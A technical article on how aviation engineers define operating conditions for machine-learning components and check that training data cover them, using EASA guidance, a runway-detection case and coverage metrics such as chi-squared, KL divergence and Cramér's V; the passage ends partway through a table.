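# Revising requirements and architecture when data cannot cover a machine-learning system's operating conditions

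## Operating conditions, learned components and data in a certified system

The data used to train and test a machine-learning component in a safety-critical product must cover the product's stated operating conditions. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, describe a case where the data fell short, involving an aircraft landing system that finds the runway with a nose-mounted camera. The system's specification at first covered every landing in which the aircraft stayed inside a defined approach cone, with no limit on weather or time of day. Labelling enough real footage would have cost too much, so the team generated images with Google Earth Studio, which renders real terrain from any chosen position but cannot simulate bad weather or produce realistic night images. The team judged that these limits were not critical and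 narrowed the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation. They later added a second image source, Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and lighting, so the restriction became obsolete.

When the data do not cover a system's operating conditions, the developer can extend the data, change the stated conditions, or change the architecture around the model. Cappi and colleagues narrowed the conditions first and then extended the data. Any of these changes requires the developer to revisit earlier work, because the requirements, data, trained model and test results all refer to the same set of conditions.

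### From aircraft requirements to a trained model

Aviation engineers develop an aircraft from the top down. They start with functions of the whole aircraft, such as landing, and assign each to one or more systems. They then break each system down into items, which are single pieces of software or hardware that a team can specify and build. At each step they turn a requirement into more detailed ones and record the link between them. For systems they follow a standard called ED-79 in Europe and ARP4754 in the United States. For software items they follow ED-12C (DO-178C), and for electronic hardware they follow ED-80 (DO-254).

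Alongside this work, engineers carry out a safety assessment, in which they work out how badly the failure of each function would affect the flight. They then assign each function a development assurance level, with A the strictest, which determines how much evidence they must provide. They do not calculate a probability of failure for the software itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reasons in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning that when a team uses recognised development methods throughout, the risk that an error leads to a failure is low enough to accept. Once the items exist, verification starts with testing each item against its requirements, then moves to the assembled system and finally the aircraft. A reviewer can trace any line of source code to the requirement it serves.

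A learned component breaks this chain near the bottom. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". Engineers still write requirements for the component, but a training algorithm sets the parameters that produce its behaviour. In a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the joint committee drafting an industry standard for machine learning in aviation said that people cannot directly understand the design of a complex model or trace its low-level design to functional needs (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

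If programmers forget the night case in conventional landing software, the night requirement has no code behind it, and a review of the links between requirements and code will find the gap. A neural network has no separate code for night and uses the same parameters for every image. It can return a box around a supposed runway in a night image whether or not its training data contained any night images. Finding the omission requires comparing the data with the stated conditions or testing the network at night. A data set therefore serves part of the purpose that detailed requirements serve in conventional software. EASA (2026) similarly told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that nobody can separate the behaviour of a machine-learning model from the data and learning process behind it.

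EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the training process. It covers all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in that process. The component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise (perform adequately on data not used to train it) and be robust. EASA keeps the older, requirements-based method for the system as a whole and changes it only for the layers that learn, so the design must have a boundary between the parts each method covers.

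### Operating conditions at each layer

The handover takes place at the ML constituent. EASA introduced this layer between system and item because those two layers were not enough. An ML constituent is a bounded set of hardware or software that supports one function of a subsystem. It contains at least one item with a learned model, and the conventional processing before and after the model. The draft industry standard has a close equivalent, but also allows a constituent to be part of a single item.

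In the runway case, the constituent has three stages. First, a learned detector draws a box around the runway in the camera image. The second stage locates the runway's four corners in the part of the image inside the box. The third stage uses no machine learning and computes the aircraft's position from the corners. Each layer of such a design has its own operating conditions.

| Layer | Its operating conditions | In the runway case |
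|---|---|---|
| Whole product | Operational domain (OD): all foreseeable conditions under which the product must fulfil its missions | Every landing that the aircraft may have to make |
| System | System ODD: the part of the OD that engineers allocate to this system | Landings inside the approach cone, from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles before the aiming point and up to 4° to either side |
| ML constituent | Constituent ODD: the conditions that engineers allocate to the constituent | What the camera and other sensors may register during those landings |
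| Model | Model ODD: the conditions for one model inside the constituent, often a smaller set | Whole camera images for the detector; only the area around the box for the second stage |

The approach cone shows how exact a system ODD can be. Cappi and colleagues define it by numerical ranges for six parameters: the distance along the track, the vertical and lateral path angles, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. Separate ranges may still describe the conditions wrongly because, as EASA points out, the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. EASA wants the OD to include such dependencies.

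Aircraft designers have always recorded operating conditions, but EASA gives two reasons why one description is not enough. Existing practice is less formal than a learned component needs, and a description of the whole system lacks the detail that engineers need to select data. For example, "mist" is an adequate entry for a landing system, but the person who assembles the images also needs to know how much contrast the images may lose.

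The terms vary between sources, which causes confusion. EASA uses "OD" for the conditions of the product or of the whole AI-based system, and reserves "ODD" for the constituent. Cappi and colleagues use "system-level ODD" for the conditions of the landing system. In the car industry, where the term began, the SAE J3016 standard for levels of driving automation attaches an ODD to "a given driving automation system or feature thereof". EASA adopted most of that definition's wording but replaced this phrase with "a given AI/ML constituent".

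Applying the term ODD one layer down, to a constituent, changes the effect of a restriction. For a self-driving car, the ODD defines where the car may drive itself, and under the related standard ISO 34503 the designers must ensure that the system switches off elsewhere. In EASA's scheme, narrowing a constituent's ODD need not reduce what the aircraft can do, because another part of the system may handle the excluded conditions, leaving the OD unchanged. If nothing else handles them, the restriction must also apply to the system and possibly to the product. In the runway case, the daylight restriction was applied to the system.

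The two industries also tend to build their descriptions differently. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai, Escorihuela and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the scenarios that car developers use, such as a particular traffic situation, with its own approach for aviation, which starts from parameters and categories of data. The difference is one of emphasis, since EASA also wants operational scenarios, including degraded ones in which the AI-based system does not perform as expected. These scenarios belong to the concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how.

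EASA does not prescribe how developers should derive a constituent ODD from the concept of operations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats this as an open question and proposes that developers define the concept of operations, the OD and a breakdown of the system's functions, then derive the constituent ODD from all three.

### The W-shaped process

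EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, worked out a process for learned components in a joint project in 2019 and 2020. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and verification going up the right. The version for machine learning looks like a W, going down to a trained model, up to a test of that model, down again to a version of it that runs on the aircraft's computer, and up through the remaining verification. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lists the steps. The consequences given below for a failed data check follow partly from that list and partly from the experience of Cappi and colleagues.

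1. **Requirements management.** Engineers write the requirements for the system or subsystem by conventional methods and allocate some of them to the learned component. The constituent ODD has to exist by the end of this step, since the data depend on it.
2. **Data management.** The team collects, labels and processes data and creates separate sets for training, validation and testing. It compares them with the data quality requirements, which are checkable statements about what the data must contain. If a set fails, the team collects more. If no available source can supply what is missing, the problem goes back to requirements management. The runway team met its gap here, when it chose an image source.
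3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, the team chooses its performance metrics, the candidate model designs and the rule for selecting among them, and sets up the hardware and software for training.
4. **Model training.** The team trains candidate models and compares them on the validation data, over and over, until it has the best performer.
5. **Learning process verification.** The team evaluates that one model on the test data, to estimate how it will perform on new inputs and to find out where it fails. The failures go to the safety assessment. They can also expose a gap that the earlier check missed, for instance too few images of certain airports or aircraft attitudes, and then the work returns to data management.
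6. **Model implementation.** Engineers convert the model to run on the onboard hardware, which usually differs from the machines that trained it.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check execution time and memory use, and confirm that the conversion has not spoiled the model's accuracy.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** A last check on the data establishes that the team used them correctly throughout and that they meet the requirements for completeness and representativeness. A gap that surfaces only now is expensive. The trained model, its test results and the onboard version all rest on the faulty data.
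9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers verify the component's requirements and then those of the system. For the system they are back on conventional ground.

The test in the fifth step is hard to repeat. A team that finds a weakness, corrects the data and tests a new model on the same test set has already learned something from that set. Going back therefore adds hours of work and also makes the second result weaker evidence about unseen inputs. Cima and colleagues permit developers to evaluate several models on test data but warn that, without careful control, they lose the guarantees the test was meant to provide.

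Cappi and colleagues call the workflow "highly iterative", although the W runs once from left to right and the only loop in the list of steps is between training and validation. They warn that engineers may have to change the operating conditions stated for the whole system, or the design of the constituent, if they cannot translate the system's conditions into properties of images or if the data set cannot meet the requirements. Both changes revise decisions that come before the data work and that the data team probably did not make. Cappi and colleagues therefore say that restrictions arising at lower levels need to be negotiated with the engineers responsible for the system.

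### Which documents are binding in December 2026

The binding law is general. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 (the Basic Regulation) and the rules made under it govern civil aviation safety in the European Union. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, whose Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. The documents that describe ODDs, learning assurance and data checks for aviation are all guidance, proposals or drafts.

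EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, the text that most developers work from, in March 2024. The paper says it is not "definitive or detailed guidance", and following it does not guarantee approval. It can still take effect in a particular project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to treat a new or unusual point. Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and only models that no longer change once EASA has approved them. EASA will initially accept aircraft applications no stricter than level C for supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers, and no stricter than level D for unsupervised learning.

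EASA released a proposed successor, Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August, according to EASA's announcement (2026). The new text adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human involvement. EASA still called it a proposed issue in its September conference paper.

The formal rulemaking is proceeding separately, under task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September, EASA had yet to respond to those comments, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until the authorities adopt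 it.

The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. Its publishers are the European body EUROCAE and the American SAE International, whose joint committee planned in August 2025 to publish it in June 2026. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. A public consultation had just opened, and a second ballot was planned for March. When June came, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report. As of late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which tracks the committee's work, listed the standard as "Draft", with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the use cases have a target of June 2027.

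Once published, ED-324/ARP6983 would be a recommended practice, not law, and applicants could use it to show compliance if the certifying authority accepted it for that purpose. Until then, researchers' reports of its contents rely on drafts or presentations, and the committee warned on its own slides that the text might change. One difference from EASA's paper already matters to developers of air traffic systems. Both documents stop at level C for supervised learning in aircraft, but for air traffic software, where level 1 is the strictest, the 2025 draft extends to level 2, which EASA's Issue 02 excludes.

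## Writing operating conditions as requirements on the data

The requirement "the system works on approach in daylight" is too vague to check a set of images against. "Approach" does not specify a distance or angle, and "daylight" covers both noon and a low sun shining into the lens. To make the requirement testable, engineers list its parameters, give each a range and a distribution, and convert them into properties of the model's inputs. They then handle parameters that depend on one another and write data quality requirements (DQRs) for the rest.

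### Parameters, ranges and distributions

Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and Escorihuela sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature, rain and dust. For a camera, they also include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch, describe the aircraft. System health parameters specify whether the function must still work when a component has worn or failed, which determines whether the data need examples from sources such as a degraded sensor.

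For the runway-finding system, Cappi and colleagues began with the operational group, because only the geometry of a landing came with precise ranges. Their approach cone is the set of all positions and attitudes within these limits:

| Parameter | Range | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | From the aircraft's nose to the aiming point, along the runway centreline |
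| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | Slope of the line between the nose and the aiming point |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Angle between that line and the centreline, seen from above |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | Runway heading |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Horizontal |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Horizontal |

The aiming point lies 300 metres beyond the threshold, the line that marks the start of the runway.

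The cone uses angles instead of heights, which accounts for the way the permitted height changes with distance. At 3 nautical miles the permitted slopes correspond to heights of about 213 to 369 metres, but at half a nautical mile to 36 to 62 metres. A single range of 36 to 369 metres would include an aircraft 369 metres up at half a nautical mile, on a descent of more than 20°. Kaakai and colleagues give a similar example for take-off. Separate ranges for speed and altitude would include an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, which they call an infeasible corner case because no runway is that high. Unless the team excludes such combinations, the data set will fail to meet its requirements because it lacks data that nobody could record.

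Any average error depends on the distribution. Suppose a detector misses 1% of runways within one nautical mile and 10% beyond it. It misses 5.5% on a test set split evenly between the two ranges, but 2.8% in service if 80% of the images there come from within one nautical mile. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore ties performance requirements to the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and calls for a validated operational design domain from which to sample the data.

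Some distributions also depend on other parameters. Cappi and colleagues suggest that the target for brightness or contrast can vary by airport, because Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. They also recommend using operational scenarios drawn from recorded traffic or known manoeuvres, such as a crosswind landing, in which the nose points away from the runway until shortly before touchdown.

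### From aircraft position to pixels

The detector receives pixels, so the team has to work out how the cone appears to the camera. Cappi and colleagues call the result the image-level ODD, which is the constituent ODD expressed as properties of images. They use two standard matrices. The extrinsic matrix contains the camera's position and attitude. It turns the location of a runway corner into coordinates relative to the camera: *X* metres to the right, *Y* metres down and *Z* metres ahead. The intrinsic matrix contains the focal length *f*, in pixels, and the image centre (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ). It places the corner at

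*u* = *c*ₓ + *f* · *X* / *Z*  and  *v* = *c*ᵧ + *f* · *Y* / *Z*,

where *u* counts pixels from the left edge and *v* from the top.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe the real system's camera. The image is 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, the focal length is 2,000 pixels, and the runway is flat, 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The aircraft descends at 3° in line with the runway, with the camera level. When the aircraft is 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, the threshold is 5,256 metres ahead and appears 2,000 × 45 / 5,256, or about 17, pixels wide.

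| | At 3 nautical miles | At 0.5 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | 5,256 m | 626 m |
| Height of the camera | 291 m | 49 m |
| Width of the threshold in the image | 17 pixels | 144 pixels |
| Height of the runway in the image | 40 pixels | 128 pixels |
| Area of the box around the runway | about 690 pixels | about 18,400 pixels |

Seen from the side of the cone, at 3 nautical miles and a lateral path angle of 4°, the same runway slants across the image and its box is 68 pixels wide instead of 17. A yaw of 10° moves the runway about 350 pixels sideways. Pitching the nose down by 8° moves the threshold from 111 pixels below the image centre to 169 above it. Repeating the calculation over the whole cone gives ranges for the position, width, height and area of the box, and the team can check every labelled image against them.

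The camera also affects how large a runway appears in the image. Cappi and colleagues consider a box of 25 by 25 pixels large enough for a person to detect a runway. If a team required at least that area, 625 pixels, the illustrative runway would just pass at 3 nautical miles. Halving the focal length would shrink its box to about 170 pixels, so the team would need a different camera or a shorter maximum distance.

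The geometry also shows that two of the stated conditions conflict. A later restriction requires the whole runway to be visible, but the distance range starts at 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point. By the definitions above, an aircraft closer than 0.16 nautical miles has already passed the threshold, so a forward-facing camera cannot show the whole runway. The team would have to raise the lower limit, measure distance from the threshold, or accept runways that are only partly visible.

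Some constituents need no such projection. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, over 25 time steps at two per second. The model's inputs are the physical quantities that describe the flight, so the constituent ODD is a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. These bounds would still allow a speed that jumps from 0 to 90 metres per second in half a second. The design includes a separate learned detector for inputs outside the expected distribution.

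### What the image shows

Geometry determines where the runway appears and how large it is. To describe its appearance and surroundings, Cappi and colleagues start from what people use to recognise a runway, which they call concepts, and sort these into four classes:

- **Primary concepts** are essential to recognition: the four-sided outline, a clear edge against the ground and the main markings. Images of runways must show them.
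- **Secondary concepts**, such as a control tower, taxiways or tyre marks, help but may be missing. The model has to cope without them, so the data need runways both with and without them.
- **Tertiary concepts**, such as vegetation, mountains or water, should make no difference. If a trained model relies on one, the team has found a bias and may need to change the data or retrain.
- **Quaternary concepts** indicate that a runway-like object is something else. Cars and a central divider, for example, identify a highway.

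The classes change with distance. In the illustrative image at 3 nautical miles, the runway is 17 pixels wide, which leaves little room for the stripes painted behind the threshold. Cappi and colleagues therefore expect a detector to rely more on the runway's outline and the wider airport from far away, and more on markings from close up. The team also cannot finish the quaternary list before training, because the list depends on the false detections of a trained model.

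No list of concepts will be exhaustive. EASA considers it impossible to codify every background an image might contain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the domain well. On that view, the image-level ODD is a partial description, and tests on varied real images have to cover some of what it leaves out.

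The list can also grow too long to use. Ten values for each of the six cone parameters give a million combinations, even without brightness or terrain. Cappi and colleagues therefore look for parameters that depend on each other and reduce the number of parameters. For example, box area follows from the aircraft's position and attitude, the runway's size and the camera. Separate target distributions for area and position could contradict each other, so a team might set a target only for position and use area as a check.

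### Four data quality requirements

Cappi and colleagues take four DQRs from a draft of ED-324/ARP6983. The draft defines them in general terms, and the team has to add the criteria that make each one testable.

Source suitability means that a source is appropriate for the task and can supply data that meet the other requirements. To show that generated images are suitable, the team compares them with real camera images against a limit set in advance. Cappi and colleagues place generated images beside a real one and note how similar the surroundings look, but they leave the systematic comparison to future work, so their data set had not yet met this requirement.

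Completeness is the extent to which the data cover the ODD according to specified criteria. A team might divide the cone into cells and require a minimum number of images in each, along with a minimum number of airports for each type of terrain. The team would then count the images and airports to show that the data meet these criteria, so every image must include the values needed to count it. The generated images include the distance to the runway, but the real footage does not, so Cappi and colleagues use the time left until landing for the footage instead.

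A data set is representative if it spans the full range of each ODD parameter and each parameter follows its specified distribution. Checking this requires a statistical comparison with the target distribution. Cappi and colleagues instead compare the training set with their test set, which they assume represents the image-level ODD faithfully. This comparison is useful, but both sets could lack the same operating conditions.

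Accuracy concerns how closely the data match the real values and how ambiguous the data are. In the runway case it depends mainly on the labels, which give the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. The labelling tool calculates these positions by projection. Cappi and colleagues conclude that this directly satisfies the requirement, but that is true only if the runway coordinates are right. With the illustrative camera, a 5-metre sideways error in a threshold corner would shift its label by 2 pixels at 3 nautical miles and by 16 pixels at half a nautical mile. The evidence should therefore include an independent check of the coordinates. In real footage, parts of the cockpit can also hide a corner.

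EASA's longer list of DQRs includes the origin of the data, protection against corruption, the labelling process and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. EASA expects stricter requirements at higher assurance levels, and might accept some overlap between training and test data for a component of low criticality. Valot and colleagues add a requirement that determines the size of the test set. With a probability of at least 99%, the error over the whole constituent ODD must lie within 5% of the error measured on the test data.

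### Deriving the constituent ODD in a table

The runway team could start from a precise geometry, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, offers a method for systems in general. The method records the OD as a table in which each row gives an attribute, its value and unit, and whether the OD includes or excludes it. The table for the constituent ODD adds columns for the distribution and the sensor that supplies the value. Developers assume that any attribute missing from the OD table does not affect the system, and they must validate that assumption.

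To derive the constituent ODD, developers keep the attributes of the OD that matter to the constituent's function. They classify each as a physical range, such as vertical speed, or as an influence on the data distribution, such as the flight rules that affect how pilots fly. Next they convert the attributes into the form in which the constituent receives them and add the characteristics of the sensors. They also add concepts specific to the task, and search standards and existing data sets for attributes they have missed. Finally, experts review the result.

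Werner and colleagues applied the method to PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. It uses neural networks to compress large tables of precomputed advice, with one constituent for climbing or descending and another for turning. Some entries for the vertical constituent show how the conditions change between layers:

| In the OD | In the vertical constituent's ODD | Distribution |
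|---|---|---|
| Altitude of each aircraft, 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Relative altitude, −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Blank |
| Vertical speed, −5,000 to 5,000 ft per minute | Unchanged | Blank |
| Latitude and longitude, any | Omitted | – |
| Positioning by GPS | GPS error, none | Constant |
| No entry | Pilot reaction time, 0 s | Constant |

The relative altitude follows from other values in the tables. If two aircraft approach each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each, they close 10,000 feet in the constituent's 60-second look-ahead time. The zero values are less well justified. Werner and colleagues take the zero reaction time from earlier research, but real pilots need time to respond, and data generated with no delay cannot show whether the advice comes early enough.

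Werner and colleagues' table for the horizontal constituent has 18 rows. For the same use case, the European research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) listed six parameters with ranges but no distributions. The newer table includes all six and adds others, such as aircraft type, without which data from helicopters could enter the set. It has more parameters than MLEAP's list but not always wider ranges. It allows up to 60 seconds before the aircraft come too close, while MLEAP allows up to 101. Werner and colleagues judged that their own method fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three.

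The format cannot express a condition that changes over time, or a range that depends on another parameter. It can record only the union of all permitted ranges, so a height range for the runway system would again allow the 20° descent.

### Common faults

A missing parameter is hard to notice because the data can still meet every written requirement. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function specified by altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) but not air temperature. In warmer air, the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model can therefore receive an altitude and Mach number within their specified ranges and return a response meant for other conditions. In the example, an input at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet produces the response suited to Mach 0.225. A runtime monitor that checks only the listed parameters will accept this input, so developers have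 to find the omission during design. EASA expects experts in both the surrounding system and the constituent to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

Testing whether data are representative is meaningless if the distribution they are tested against has no justification. Werner and colleagues fill in the distribution column only for constants and expect to complete it once they have collected the data, but a data set will always match a distribution that the team derived from it. They also argue that specifying a distribution for turning capability prevents a bias towards straight flight, yet their table leaves that cell blank. EASA lists the lack of reliable information about distributions as a major difficulty in assessing completeness. According to Werner and colleagues, EASA's guidance does not make clear whether developers may define a constituent ODD from collected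 data. They derive it from the system downwards, while *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) starts from the data.

Traffic records or weather archives can show how often each operating condition occurs. If they were not used to build the data set, a team can use them to set a target that the data set could fail to meet. Without such records, the team can report the error separately for each part of a condition's range, which requires no assumption about how often each part occurs.

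Requirements on the inputs can also fail to correspond to the system's operating conditions. Suppose a team sets a minimum image contrast because the detector fails below it. Mist, a low sun and worn runway markings can all lower contrast, so the limit excludes some landings that the system ODD includes, and the system's engineers cannot tell which. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* identifies this mismatch between system-level and data-level boundaries as a key challenge.

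EASA wants developers to trace each parameter of the constituent ODD to the OD where a counterpart exists. They must pass any requirement without such a link, called a derived requirement, to the system's engineers and to the safety assessment. In the helicopter project, one derived requirement is that the constituent marks the weight estimate as invalid when the inputs break rules that combine limits on several parameters. The developers may use these rules to exclude combinations of values for which they have too little data or the model performs poorly. Someone then has to translate each rule back into flight conditions so that the designers of the alerting system know when no estimate will be available.

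In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe (2026) proposes maintaining links between the ODD and the data in both directions. He describes the ODD of a vehicle or drone as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's possible motion, the other traffic and the surroundings, and maps each scenario to the data points that match it. Developers can remove data points that match no scenario, and must collect more for scenarios that have too few. The proposal is a doctoral research plan, and Rabe has not yet tested it on the public driving data sets he names.

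## Measuring whether the data set meets the requirements

Testers of conventional software can measure which lines of code their tests run. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains that this measure does not work for a neural network, because tests reach 100% too easily and the result cannot reveal that data are missing. Developers therefore measure the data against the constituent ODD. They check that the values span each parameter's range, that every part of the range contains data, that the data follow the target distribution, and that values of different parameters occur together. EASA (2024) told its AI conference that completeness and representativeness often go unaddressed and that few tools exist for assessing them.

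*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies the first three checks to the vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance networks in PYCASX. The data set for each network had 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters. The team had run those simulations for other purposes, so gaps were to be expected.

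### Range

The range check compares the lowest and highest values in the data with the limits in the ODD. Stefani and colleagues express the result as range utilisation, the span of the data divided by the span of the ODD. Range utilisation was 93% for relative altitude in the vertical network. It was 375% for time to closest approach, which the ODD limits to between 0 and 40 seconds, partly because the recordings continued after the aircraft had passed each other.

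A score above 100% shows that some data lie outside the ODD, but not that the data reach both limits. Data running from 20 to 60 seconds would score 100% against a range of 0 to 40 seconds but leave half of that range empty. A team should therefore compare the data with each limit separately.

The team should also count how much of the data lies inside the ODD, because data outside it is not evidence of coverage. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* did this for LARD, the runway image set that Cappi and colleagues had examined. Of its 12,212 generated training images, 7,868 (64%) lay inside the landing cone. The paper presents this as an example of the problems that differing ODD definitions cause. The image records give the aircraft's position, its attitude and an estimated time of day, but nothing about weather or lighting, so the researchers checked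 only the cone and not the restriction to clear daylight.

The other 4,344 images show positions from which the system does not have to find the runway, so they are not a coverage gap. The 64% also does not measure how much of the cone the remaining images cover. A team citing all 12,212 images as evidence would overstate its relevant data by 55%. The researchers removed the outside images before training a detector for their experiments with runtime monitors. The remaining 7,868 images showed only 27 runways. Images of one runway are so alike that the researchers kept each runway entirely in either the training or the validation set. For anything that varies by airport, such as terrain or the condition of the markings, the sample size is closer to 27 than to 7,868.

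### Bin coverage

Next, the team divides each range into bins and counts how many contain data. Stefani and colleagues used 100 bins for most parameters, which makes each relative-altitude bin 56 feet high. Wider bins can hide gaps, while some very narrow bins will be empty by chance. Stefani and colleagues fixed the number of bins in advance so that nobody could merge bins to pass, and they required at least one row in every bin before the distribution check.

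Four of the eight parameters failed. The worst was the aircraft's own vertical speed, for which the data spanned 88% of the range but filled only 64.35% of the bins. With 100 bins, coverage should be a whole percentage, so the published figures seem to come from a different set of bins, which the paper does not describe.

The study acknowledges that one row per bin is a weak requirement. A single image can expose a failure, but if the detector succeeds on it, the team still knows almost nothing about the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails in fewer than 1% of cases, a team needs about 300 independent test cases with no failures.

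*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher minimum for driving data. It describes each scene by the patterns it contains, such as an approach to an intersection with another vehicle ahead, and counts how often each combination of patterns occurs. If a combination occurs *c* times and the required minimum is *n*, its coverage is min(*n*, *c*) / *n*. With a minimum of 300, a combination that occurs 75 times has a coverage of 0.25. However, the scenes are half a second apart, so a car that waits at a crossing for one minute contributes 120 nearly identical scenes. Counting separate drives or encounters would better show how much independent evidence there is.

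### Three measures of distribution

Once every bin contains data, the team compares the proportions with the target distribution. Let *pᵢ* be the share that the target assigns to bin *i*, *qᵢ* the share of the data in that bin, and *n* the number of samples. The three measures are:

- Chi-squared: χ² = *n* · Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)² / *pᵢ*
- Kullback-Leibler divergence: *D* = Σ *pᵢ* · ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)
- Cramér's V: *V* = √(χ² / *n*) = √(Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)² / *pᵢ*)

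All three are zero when the data match the target exactly.

The chi-squared test checks whether a mismatch is larger than chance would explain. The team compares χ² with a critical value that depends on the number of bins. At the usual 5% significance level, χ² will exceed this value for one in twenty samples that come from the target. The approximation behind the test requires an expected count of about five or more in each bin.

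For a given mismatch, χ² grows with the number of samples, so the test does not measure how much the mismatch matters. Suppose the target splits a parameter evenly between two bins and the data split it 50.1% to 49.9%. With 1,000 samples, χ² is 0.004, far below the critical value of 3.84. With 1.97 million, it is 7.9, and the test rejects the data. Stefani and colleagues found this problem in practice with time to closest approach in the vertical network. Its distribution was almost perfectly uniform, as the target required, but the chi-squared test rejected it for every number of bins they tried. The test also assumes independent samples, and successive rows from one simulated flight are not independent.

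Small data sets pose different difficulties. EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried such tests in their ForMuLA project (2023) for a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project used chi-squared and three other tests to compare the durations of flight phases with normal distributions in the ODD. The project team reported that a test could reject data that looked like a good match. Changing the significance level could change the result, but the team would then have to justify the new level. Too few samples, or bins with very small expected counts, also made the results less reliable.

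**Kullback-Leibler divergence** is most sensitive to bins where the target expects data and the data set has little. It responds much less to excess data, because bins with too much data contribute negative terms. An empty bin makes the divergence infinite. Analysts avoid this by giving empty bins a small artificial share, called a floor, and rescaling the shares to add up to one. Stefani and colleagues use a floor of 10⁻⁶.

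**Cramér's V** measures the overall size of the mismatch and does not grow with the number of samples. It needs no floor, since an empty bin adds its target share to the sum. It is less sensitive than the divergence to missing rare conditions. In this use, V can exceed 1, and its maximum depends on the bins, so results from different numbers of bins are hard to compare.

EASA's guidance mentions chi-squared among suitable tests but sets no limits for the other two measures. Stefani and colleagues propose these, as engineering guidance only:

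| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

None of the three measures accounts for the order of the bins, so data that fall one bin too high count the same as data at the opposite end of the range. A data set can also be rated "good" when it is missing a condition. If the data lack a bin with a target share of 1% but otherwise match the target, the divergence is about 0.08 and V about 0.10, both "good". The bin-coverage check comes first because that 1% of landings may include the most dangerous ones.

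### How conventions change the verdict

Suppose that a landing system must work in four kinds of visibility. The numbers are illustrative, and the data contain no fog at all.

| Visibility | Target share | Share of data | Contribution to divergence, floor 10⁻⁶ | Contribution to V² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.173 | 0.067 |
| Haze | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| Mist | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.120 | 0.049 |
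| Fog | 0.05 | 0 | 0.541 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.191 |

The divergence is about 0.59 and V is √0.191, or about 0.44, so both fail. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the fog bin, where the analyst chose the number used as the data share. With the same images and a floor of 10⁻³, that bin contributes 0.196 instead of 0.541, and the total falls to 0.24, which is "moderate".

Other choices also affect the result:

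| Convention | Divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
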